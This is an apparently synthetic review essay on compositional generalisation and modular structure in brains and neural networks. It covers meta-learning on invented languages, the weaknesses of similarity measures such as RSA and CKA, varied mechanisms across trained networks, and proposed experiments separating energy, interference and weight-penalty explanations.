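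The hippocampus represented the separate features in a high-dimensional, parallel format. In *Neural Mechanism of Compositional Generalization*, a conference report on the same task, Liang, Klein-Flugge and Summerfield (2025) found that the hippocampus aligned the two rules, so that moving along the colour axis changed the activity in a similar direction to moving along the shape axis. The code matched the top of the screen with the right in some people and with the left in others. The hippocampus therefore seems to represent something the rules have in common, such as progress along a line, while the prefrontal cortex combines them.

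Patterns may also add automatically, without any inference. *The coding of multiple visual features in visual working memory* reports that the response to two objects is close to the average of the responses to each alone, both when people see the objects and when they remember them. This doesn't apply directly to a coloured shape, which is one object, but it shows that automatic addition is possible. In the conference report, 41 people generalised and 15 did not. Automatic averaging should occur in both groups, whereas a mechanism for solving the task should be stronger in the people who generalised.

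Recordings from single neurons suggest that monkeys reuse parts when they draw. *Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex* (2026) proposes that the brain generalises by recombining discrete units, much as a child can draw an imaginary animal from familiar body parts. Consistent with this hypothesis, Schenkman (2026) writes in *Cortical area remixes macaques' knowledge blocks to solve new problems* that when monkeys drew complex shapes, their neural activity reflected the patterns seen when they drew the simpler component shapes.

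None of these tasks requires the brain to keep track of roles, because a cyan crab is the same as a crab that is cyan. Zheng, Garvert and den Ouden (2025), in *Abstract rule generalization for composing novel meaning recruits a frontoparietal control network*, used a partly invented language in which order matters. The ending "-kla" reverses the meaning of the word before it, so "good-kla" means "bad". The meaning of a word depends on whether the added part comes before or after the stem, whereas simply summing the patterns for the two parts would give the same result in either order. Understanding new words involved frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain. This suggests where the brain applies such rules, but doesn't show how it represents the roles.

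### Following instructions for a new task

People usually learn a new laboratory task from a few sentences. *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons* (Riveland and Pouget, 2024) models this by connecting a language model to a recurrent network that performs 50 tasks like those described earlier. The language model turns a written instruction into 64 numbers, which replace the usual rule input. Riveland and Pouget trained each network on 45 tasks, then gave it instructions for the other five and measured its accuracy on the first attempt.

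| Source of information about the task | Accuracy on unpractised tasks |
|---|---|
| A separate input line for each task | 39% |
| Counts of the words in the instruction | 64% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68% |
| Large version of Sentence-BERT | 83% |
| Task structure coded by hand | 88% |

The accuracy in the first row is well above what an untrained network would achieve because all the tasks share some requirements, such as waiting for the signal to respond. GPT-2 XL was trained only to predict the next word. Sentence-BERT was also trained to judge how the meanings of two sentences relate, and it did better despite being much smaller. When the researchers held out four to six related tasks from the same family, Sentence-BERT's accuracy fell to 71%, about the same as with the hand-coded structure.

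Cross-condition generalisation helps explain the differences. In one unpractised task, the network had to choose the weaker of two stimuli in channel 1. It had practised choosing the weaker stimulus in channel 2 and the stronger one in both channels. With Sentence-BERT, the direction from "stronger" to "weaker" was similar in both channels, and the network was right 82% of the time. With GPT-2 XL, the two channels shared no clear direction, and accuracy was 6%. This is far below the usual baseline, so the network was probably choosing the stronger stimulus.

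Across unpractised tasks, cross-condition generalisation correlated with accuracy at 0.61, so it accounts for a little over a third of the variance. The link also depends partly on how well the network processes the instruction. If "weaker" is processed incorrectly, the network's activity will be in the wrong place and its answer will be wrong, even if its recurrent connections could have done the task. In Sentence-BERT, the parallel structure was already present in the intermediate layers, before any information reached the recurrent network, so much of the composition happened in the language model.

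Riveland and Pouget also trained networks to describe a task in words after working it out from feedback. A second network that had practised all the tasks followed these descriptions with 93% accuracy. When the researchers copied the first network's 64 numbers into the second instead of using words, accuracy fell to 31%. The two networks had the same design and abilities, but training had given them different internal codes.

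### Invented words and a network that practises learning

Lake and Baroni made the best-known comparison between people and a network on new combinations. They taught 25 people a tiny language whose words stood for coloured circles or for operations on them. "Dax" meant red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Fep" repeated the previous colour three times, "blicket" alternated the colours on either side of it, and "kiki" swapped what came before and after it. So "wif blicket dax kiki lug" meant blue, green, red, green. Participants saw 14 examples and had to work out ten new instructions.

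The network was a small transformer with about 1.4 million parameters. It was trained on 100,000 episodes, each with a new set of word meanings and rules, so memorising any one language would not have helped. It had to learn how to infer a language from examples, which researchers call meta-learning. In the test, its weights stayed fixed and it received the same 14 examples as the people.

| | People | Network |
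|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers that were longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave one circle for each word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors with "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

People were mostly systematic, which supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's first premise, but they also had habits that caused errors. The network's similar mistakes are less impressive than they seem, because Lake and Baroni deliberately included human-like errors in its training, at about the rate they had observed in people. The results also come from the most systematic of ten training runs. The network from that run made no mistakes when it always gave its most probable answer.

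The network predicted people's answers about as well as a symbolic model with the same habits built in. It did much better than the symbolic model on a second test, in which people guessed the meanings of unknown words without any examples. In that test, it could learn patterns in the human answers that the symbolic model's designers hadn't thought to include.

Lake and Baroni also tested the method on SCAN, a set of commands such as "walk twice" that a network has to translate into actions. An ordinary transformer that had seen "jump" only on its own failed on 99% of new commands that contained it. Meta-learning reduced the error rate to 0.2%. But on commands that needed longer sequences of actions than any in training, and on three kinds of new sentence structure in another test, the error rate was still 100%. The authors concluded that the method works when a new problem resembles the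 practice episodes, even if the particular question is new. (By 2025, a small transformer that refined its answers step by step with the help of extracted schemas had exceeded 99% on every part of SCAN.)

Lake and Baroni presented their result as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2023) disagreed in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity challenge still stands*. The dispute is largely about the second premise. If a theory must explain why minds are necessarily systematic, a network that becomes systematic only after 100,000 suitable episodes doesn't meet the challenge, and its failures outside those episodes count further against it. If people acquire systematicity, the network is a possible model of how practice could produce it. Lake and Baroni note that children's ability to combine meanings changes between infancy and preschool, but they don't claim that children learn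 from anything like the network's training episodes.

Learning depends on the structure of the material as well as on the learner. *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure* (2024) reports that people, large language models and small recurrent networks all learn an artificial language better when its labels are more compositional.

### Larger models

Meta-learning also helps networks generalise on the pirate task. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) gave transformers a version of the task with animals in place of shapes. Networks that started from random weights could learn the nine training cues but not generalise to the other 16. After training on many similar tasks, the same kind of network could generalise from nine examples in its input, with no change to its weights.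 Like people, it did better when the examples came in blocks.

The researchers had designed the practice tasks to encourage this preference for blocks, so they also tested two language models without this practice, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, giving them the nine examples as text. Both models generalised well to the other cues and did better with blocks. They did poorly when the researchers rotated the grid so that each feature affected both coordinates.

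These networks have no built-in module for colour or for animals, and no gates like those of Dekker and colleagues. They may still have developed separate subspaces, like the ones for syntax and meaning that Saha and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL, but correct answers alone can't show whether they did.

Russin and colleagues also found that a network that solves a task from the examples in its input remembers little once the examples are gone, because it makes few errors and its weights hardly change. Limiting its access to the examples slowed learning but improved its later memory. The researchers point to a similar trade-off in people, who learn faster but retain less when they can hold the whole task in working memory.

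In 2023, Lake and Baroni's preliminary tests suggested that systematicity was still a challenge, or at least an open question, for GPT-4. That model, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are now several generations old, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what current models can do. Momennejad and Raileanu cite systems in which language models discovered new mathematics by writing and testing programs, which would hardly be possible without combining familiar operations in new ways. They don't regard these systems as fully compositional, because the systems search over fragments of code rather than a small set of basic operations. But it is no longer plausible that neural networks in general can't handle new combinations.

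Researchers have also begun to identify the parts that language models reuse. Momennejad and Raileanu describe work in which adding a particular direction to a model's activity makes the model perform a particular transformation. They also cite a 2026 analysis that breaks down a model's activity during reasoning into operations such as comparing, verifying and retrieving the nearest match.

It is hard to know which combinations are new to models trained on a large part of the internet. Lake and Baroni's design largely avoids this problem because it randomly assigns meanings to invented words, so no text could contain the answers. Testing current models and people on the same newly generated languages, with instructions longer than any in the examples, would be a fairer comparison than using an old public test.

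### When modules are not enough

A network with reusable parts built in may still not generalise as people do. Dekker and colleagues tried one with separate pathways for colour and shape that met in a common hidden layer, and it did not reproduce the human results. Keeping the features apart doesn't determine which movement each should control, and that was the difficult part of the task.

*Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* shows more clearly what modules lack. Each of its tasks applies three operations in turn to a list of six numbers. Each operation shifts the list by zero to five places and lasts for three, four or five steps, depending on the operation. The model has a small recurrent network, or module, for each operation, and a gating network that learns which operations can follow which. The training data doesn't specify the operations, but each module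 learns to perform one of them.

To solve a new task, the model keeps several possible sequences of modules and drops those that don't fit the feedback. It can find the right sequence from a single example without changing any weights. An ordinary recurrent network with an input that identified each task learned the training tasks but did poorly on new ones.

The researchers then replaced the gating network with one that treated every module as equally likely to come next. The model could still solve tasks when feedback came at every step, but it failed when feedback was rare. In a task of 12 steps, six modules allow 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, sequences. If the task consists of three operations with fixed durations, at most 216 sequences are possible. Using this constraint, the full model could solve tasks four times as long as any in its training, even with little feedback.

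This makes the distinction between reuse and composition measurable. The gating network determines how the modules are combined, somewhat like a grammar. Learning both at once is difficult, because the gating network can't learn when to use a module that doesn't yet do anything useful, and a module can't specialise if the gating network uses it inconsistently. The same paper cites earlier evidence that the modules networks develop by themselves may not be the best ones. Its model avoids part of the problem by fixing the number of modules in advance, but it therefore can't add a module for a task that needs a new operation.

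## When a resemblance supports a shared explanation

Monkeys, mice, small recurrent networks and large language models all have some separate or reusable parts. Han and colleagues use an argument from evolutionary biology to generalize from one such resemblance. Bats and cetaceans (whales and dolphins) evolved echolocation separately, which biologists take as evidence that it solves a problem both groups faced. Brains and language models both have partly separate parts for language and for formal, physical and social reasoning, so Han and colleagues suggest by analogy that intelligent systems in general tend to develop modules.

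The argument has three premises:

1. The two systems developed independently.
2. They ended up with the same structure.
3. The match does not come from the tasks and inputs that researchers chose, or from the way they measured it.

If all three hold, a common cause probably produced both structures. The evidence for one is stronger when the match would be unlikely without it. By Bayes' rule, the match multiplies the odds of a common cause by the probability of the match with a common cause divided by its probability without one. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the odds rise ninefold, but if they are 0.9 and 0.8, the odds rise by only an eighth.

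### Did the two systems develop independently?

Language models are a doubtful case, because they learn from text that people wrote. That text is already partly sorted by kind of thinking, with computer code in code files, arithmetic in textbooks, and guesses about other people's motives in novels. People also learn some of these divisions from their culture, since programming is far too recent for the brain to have evolved an area for it. A model and a reader's brain may therefore have similar divisions because both learned them from the same body of writing.

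But text doesn't specify which units a model should use, and a network without specialised units could in principle predict the same text. Learning from human text therefore explains where the boundaries fall more easily than why specialised units exist. Training a model on data without human authors, such as simulated physics, computer-generated proofs and records of games between artificial agents, would help separate the two questions.

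Agreement among models is also weaker evidence than it seems. The pattern of overlap between tasks was similar in the six models that Han and colleagues studied (mean rank correlation 0.70), but all six are transformers trained on similar text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that earlier work attributes convergence among networks to shared training data, scale and objectives. After correcting similarity scores for statistical bias, it finds that the evidence for convergence depends on whether one compares the overall arrangement of items or only their local arrangement.

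The small recurrent networks that neuroscientists train on laboratory tasks have never seen human text. Their weak point is the choice of tasks.

### Do the tasks supply the structure?

The 20 tasks in the 2019 multitask study combine a small number of operations, so any efficient learner would find parts to reuse. The monkeys in Tafazoli and colleagues' study practised three tasks that the researchers had also built from shared parts. If animals and networks both reuse parts in these experiments, the common cause may be the design of the tasks.

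Results from networks trained on other tasks give this objection some support. Johnston and Fusi's networks developed no shared code when the tasks had no common structure, and Driscoll and colleagues' networks had separate motifs for task periods with unusual demands.

However, everyday actions also share parts. Reaching for a cup and reaching for a door handle both require guiding a hand. If natural problems share parts, and both brains and networks reflect this, then the structure of those problems is a real shared explanation, just as the properties of air help explain why both birds and bats have wings. An experiment with a modular task set still can't show how much a brain or network would reuse if the tasks had less in common. Researchers could test this by varying how many operations the tasks share while keeping their number and difficulty constant. Reuse would be especially informative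 in an animal or network whose tasks shared few operations.

The inputs used for a comparison matter even after training is over. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a common method, measures the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of conditions in each system, then correlates the two lists of distances. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) examined how much the result depends on the conditions by comparing 27 representations of speech with the acoustic layout of vowels in 15 languages. This layout depends on two resonances of the vocal tract, which researchers can measure directly from recordings, so the correct answer was known in advance.

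Trained speech and audio models matched the layout better than simple spectral features did, by 0.0545. Choosing a different set of the same number of vowels changed this advantage by 0.146 on average, whereas increasing the number from 5 to 28 changed it by only 0.005. Untrained networks had a median score of 0.50, and a network trained on images scored 0.33, so a system can reach a fairly high correlation without having learned anything about speech. Despite the effect of vowel choice, Khaous and Wisniewski could reliably rank the models, but not the languages.

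### What similarity scores miss

Alternatives to RSA include centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two systems' tables of inner products between activity patterns; Procrustes analysis, which rotates one set of patterns to fit the other as closely as possible; and encoding models. All these methods can give a high score to systems that differ in an important way.

The toy system shows how this can happen with CKA. Suppose that colour contributes a variance of 1 to its activity and shape contributes 0.1, and that a second system represents colour identically but doesn't represent shape at all. With tables of inner products K and L, the score is

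CKA = ⟨K, L⟩/(‖K‖·‖L‖) = 1/√(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.995

The second system doesn't distinguish triangles from circles, but its CKA score is almost perfect. CKA effectively squares the variances, so weaker signals hardly count. Procrustes analysis is more sensitive to them. On a scale from 0 degrees for a perfect match to 90 degrees for no match, the two systems are 6 degrees apart by CKA and 18 degrees apart by Procrustes.

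Real recordings have the same problem. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) adjusted random noise until its similarity to recordings from monkeys was close to the maximum. In one experiment, the monkeys had to judge either colour or motion. Noise optimised for CKA still carried less information about which judgement was required than the monkeys' neurons did.

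There was also no universal threshold for a good score. For one set of recordings, the score at which the optimised data carried most of the relevant information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. When Cloos and colleagues compared trained recurrent networks with the recordings, different measures ranked different networks as most like the brain.

Features that are simple to compute tend to produce stronger signals. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to report two features of its input, one easy (a linear function) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). The network learned both perfectly, but in the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained more than half of the variance and the hard one about 5%. Measured by RSA, this network was very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and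 very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard tasks could even score as less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks.

Part of the reason is that networks usually learn easy features first. Hard features, such as exclusive-or, can also have several codes that no linear map can convert into one another, so similarity scores may be particularly poor at detecting shared conjunction codes. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data. The steps of the calculation have a meaningful relation to the problem, but the stored patterns look nothing like the unencrypted ones.

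Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that two networks can compute the same function with different hidden activity, or different functions with identical hidden activity. Their networks are linear, with output W₂W₁x for an input x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, transforms the hidden activity but leaves the output unchanged. Braun and colleagues used this kind of freedom to arrange the hidden activity for a set of items into the outline of an elephant without changing the network's output.

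Limited data also make similarity scores less reliable. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that CKA can report spurious similarity, depending on the ratio of features to samples, and that recording only some of the neurons distorts the scores. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) summarises further objections, including one by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, who question whether evolution optimised the visual system to classify objects. If it didn't, a shared goal of classifying objects can't explain why the visual system resembles a network trained to do so.

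Defenders of these comparisons have suggested several improvements. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) tests measures on systems whose differences are already known, such as networks with different architectures, and combines measures that capture different aspects of similarity. This should catch errors like the one in the toy example if at least one measure is sensitive to weak signals.

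*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a model's similarity to animals' brains with the similarity between one animal's brain and another's. A model passes if it differs from the animals' brains no more than they differ from each other. A complete model of the brain must also behave like the animals. Models already reach about 90% of the similarity between animals in some standard tests on the visual cortex, but they fall far short in part of the monkey frontal cortex.

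This gives the scores a natural scale, but it has the weaknesses of whichever measure one uses. Two animals' brains may be alike only in their strongest signals, and a model could match those while missing the rest. Feather and colleagues also count a model as passing when a statistical test finds no difference, which is an easy result to get with few animals. Many of the experiments described earlier used two monkeys, which provide only one pair to compare.

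Lampinen and colleagues favour a pragmatic standard. They count a pattern as a representation if a decoder can reliably read the information from it and changing the pattern changes behaviour as expected. Fitted decompositions of activity should meet the same standard, even if they pass controls with random maps and shuffled labels.

### One behaviour, several mechanisms

Even with better measures, two systems might still solve the same problem in different ways. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, varying the architecture, activation function, size and weight penalty. In one task, a network had to remember three yes-or-no values, which could change at any time. Nearly all the networks stored each of the eight possible combinations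 as a stable fixed point at the corner of a cube, with saddle points between the corners that guided the changes.

The geometry of the networks' activity was much less similar, and it depended on the architecture and the activation function. In another task, trained and untrained networks had a higher similarity score than two trained networks with different activation functions. Comparing geometry could therefore miss a mechanism that two systems share.

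However, the common dynamics were not completely universal. Maheswaranathan and colleagues left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which were fewer than 10% of the networks. In a task of adding up one of two noisy signals, all the networks used lines of approximately fixed points, but some architectures spread the sum over more directions than others.

*Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Turner, Dabholkar and Barak, 2021) reports greater variety in other tasks. In one, a network received a "ready" pulse and then a "set" pulse, and had to wait for the same interval again before producing a "go" pulse. Some networks timed both intervals with the same path through activity space, while others used a separate path for each. Networks trained on the same task with the same method can therefore differ in whether they reuse a part.

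All these networks performed well on the intervals used in training. When the "set" pulse came later than in training, a network that reused one path could produce its response before the pulse arrived, because the path led straight to the response. Turner and colleagues sorted 400 ordinary networks by a simplified map of their dynamics, and four types accounted for 93% of them. Architecture also affected the solution, since one type that never appeared among these 400 was the most common in networks with a kind of gated unit.

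The two studies may have reached different conclusions because they used different tasks. Turner and colleagues suggest that solutions vary less when a network must produce an informative output throughout a trial, as in the 2019 tasks, than when it responds only at the end.

Ordinary training may also find only some of the possible solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* describes 40 networks trained on the memory-pro task, all of which developed the ring attractor that Driscoll and colleagues had found. The researchers then trained another network with a penalty if its activity could predict that of a network of the first kind, excluding the activity that produces the output. The new network had no ring and stored the direction in a code that rotated over time.

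This solution was worse than the usual one when the memory period was short, but better when the period was long and the inputs were noisy. The ring is therefore not the only way to do the task, so something besides the task must explain why a brain has one, perhaps a similar tendency toward simple solutions. We don't yet know whether such alternatives exist for networks that learn many tasks, and the need to share parts between tasks could rule many of them out.

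The boundaries between modules can also vary. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms. The slowest rhythm had its own population of units in every network, but how much the other three rhythms shared units varied between networks. Someone who compared a brain with only one of these networks could mistake an accident of training for a general principle, or miss a match that most of the others would have shown.

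Animals also solve the same task in different ways. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (2024), Pagan, Tang and colleagues trained rats to listen to a rapid series of sounds. Each sound came from the left or right and was high or low in pitch. Depending on a cue, the rat had to report either the more frequent side or the more frequent pitch, and ignore the other feature.

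In their theory, evidence accumulates along a line of stable states, and a sound that pushes activity in direction i moves the state along this line by s·i. The selection vector s summarises how the recurrent connections turn a brief push into a lasting change. A sound must have a larger effect when its feature is relevant, and the difference between the two contexts is

s_rel·i_rel − s_irr·i_irr = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī

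where a bar means the average over the two contexts and Δ means the difference between them. For example, suppose a sound always pushes activity in the direction (1, 0), and the selection vector is (1, 0) when the feature is relevant and (0, 1) when it isn't. The sound then moves the choice by 1 or by 0. The result is the same if the selection vector stays at (1, 0) and the push changes to (0, 1). Dividing changes in the push into those along the line of choices and those at right angles to it gives three mechanisms:

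| What changes with context | When the contexts begin to differ along the line |
|---|---|
| The push, along the line | Immediately |
| The push, at right angles to the line | Gradually |
| The selection vector | Gradually |

Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on the task, and most of them relied on changes in the selection vector. An earlier resemblance between monkey recordings and trained networks had made this the leading explanation for the brain. But when the researchers designed networks to use the other mechanisms, the usual plots of population activity looked much like the recordings in every case, so the resemblance wasn't evidence for one mechanism over the others. The seven rats they recorded varied widely in how quickly the effect of context appeared, and the same rat could differ between the two features.

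### Energy or interference?

Even if brains and language models share a modular structure, its cause still has to be explained. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and giving each kind of task its own neurons saves energy by letting most of them stay quiet at any moment. Language models are under no such constraint in training, so Han and colleagues conclude that the constraint isn't necessary for specialisation. They suggest that interference between tasks may be enough to produce it. To predict a word near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to parse the sentence, eliminate suspects, guess at motives and work out the path of a bullet. If the representations used for these tasks overlap, they may corrupt one another, and learning in one domain may overwrite what the model has learned in another.

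The conclusion about energy is the safer of the two, because one system that has modules without an energy cost is enough to establish it. But the modules must be of the same kind as the brain's, and those in language models are intermingled, so energy and wiring costs could still explain the brain's layout. These costs could also be the cause of specialisation in the brain even if specialisation can arise elsewhere without them, just as lightning starts many forest fires although fires can start without it.

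The case for interference is weaker because Han and colleagues didn't vary the amount of interference. Avoiding interference also doesn't require separate units. When a layer of a network learns from an example with activity pattern a, gradient descent changes its weights by η·δ·aᵀ, where η is the learning rate and δ is the error signal. The layer's response to another pattern b then changes by η·δ·(a·b), which is zero if the patterns are at right angles. Such patterns can share units, as they do in the tanh networks trained on many tasks. Interference can therefore explain why patterns have separate directions, but not why units specialise.

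Weight penalties are another possible cause. Developers usually train language models with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and works much like a penalty on squared weights. Braun and colleagues prove that in linear networks with one hidden layer, minimising the total squared weights leaves only one possible pattern of similarity between items. The training data determine that pattern, so the geometry cannot vary as it could in the elephant example.

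A linear network that has to output the shape and colour it receives as inputs can represent them in its hidden layer by two vectors of length 1. If the vectors are at right angles, the squared weights into and out of the layer add up to 4. The total rises to 4.7 if the vectors are 60 degrees apart and to 68 if they are 10 degrees apart, because separating nearly parallel vectors takes large output weights. Weight penalties thus favour distinct directions, as interference does. But a penalty on squared weights, like one on squared activity, can't make units specialise by itself.

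Noise in the weights could have similar effects. According to Braun and colleagues, the linear networks that best tolerate random changes in their weights are those that minimise

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where W₁X is the hidden activity for all the training inputs. The first term is the total squared activity, which Dorrell and colleagues used to represent the energy cost of firing. A network that has to withstand noisy weights is therefore under the same pressure as one that has to save energy, even if activity costs it nothing. Noise in the inputs doesn't restrict the hidden code in this way, and neither does the need to generalise to new data.

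Connections in the brain are noisy, and the random order of training examples constantly perturbs a language model's weights. Robustness to such changes could be a shared cause, distinct from energy and interference. This is still a hypothesis, because the proofs cover only linear networks and the experiments on nonlinear ones were small.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Matched ablations would show whether two systems use a similar structure in the same way. Researchers could train networks on the three tasks of Tafazoli and colleagues, find the colour subspace with the same kind of decoder, and remove it. If the monkeys use their colour subspace as the networks do, disrupting it should impair both colour tasks and spare the shape task, while an equally large disruption in a random direction should do less harm. Disrupting the monkeys' subspace would require controlling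 many neurons precisely at once, which is currently more practical in mice than in monkeys.

It makes sense to try the ablation first on networks built to use different mechanisms. If they all lose the same abilities, researchers can't use the experiment to tell which mechanism the animal uses. If they lose different abilities, researchers can publish a prediction from each network before recording anything.

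Pagan and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind. If context changes a sound's effect immediately, it should alter the influence of late sounds on the rat's choice as much as that of earlier ones, but if the change is gradual, it should alter the influence of late sounds less. The timing in a rat's neural activity should therefore predict the timing in its behaviour. Across the two features in seven rats, the correlation between the neural and behavioural measures was −0.73, close to the strong negative correlation the theory predicts. The researchers used sounds from the first half of the trial for the neural measure and from the second half for the behavioural one, so the correlation couldn't have arisen by chance from using the same sounds for both.

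The interval task of Turner and colleagues allows a similar test. Researchers could train animals on a limited range of intervals, use neural recordings to predict which animals time both intervals with the same path, and then delay the "set" signal beyond the familiar range. Animals that reuse one path should tend to respond too early. Because individuals may differ, researchers would have to make the prediction for each animal rather than for the average.

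To identify a cause, researchers have to change it in both brains and networks. They can't remove the energy cost of firing from an animal, but they can change the conditions under which energy use favours specialised cells. According to Dorrell and colleagues' theory, cells should mix two variables if extreme values of the two never occur together. Interference alone gives no reason to expect this if the variables stay equally correlated and the need to use both is unchanged. Researchers could therefore train mice, networks with a penalty on activity, and networks without one, each with and without the extreme combinations. If the energy explanation is right, removing those combinations should make cells more mixed in the mice and the penalised networks, but make little difference in the unpenalised networks.

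Interference is easier to vary. Researchers could train language models on the same social and physical problems, either in passages that require both kinds of reasoning at once or in separate documents, while keeping the amount of text and the weight decay constant. They could also train animals on two tasks, either together or in separate sessions. If doing both at once causes specialisation, the parts that handle each task should separate more when the tasks are combined, in both animals and models.
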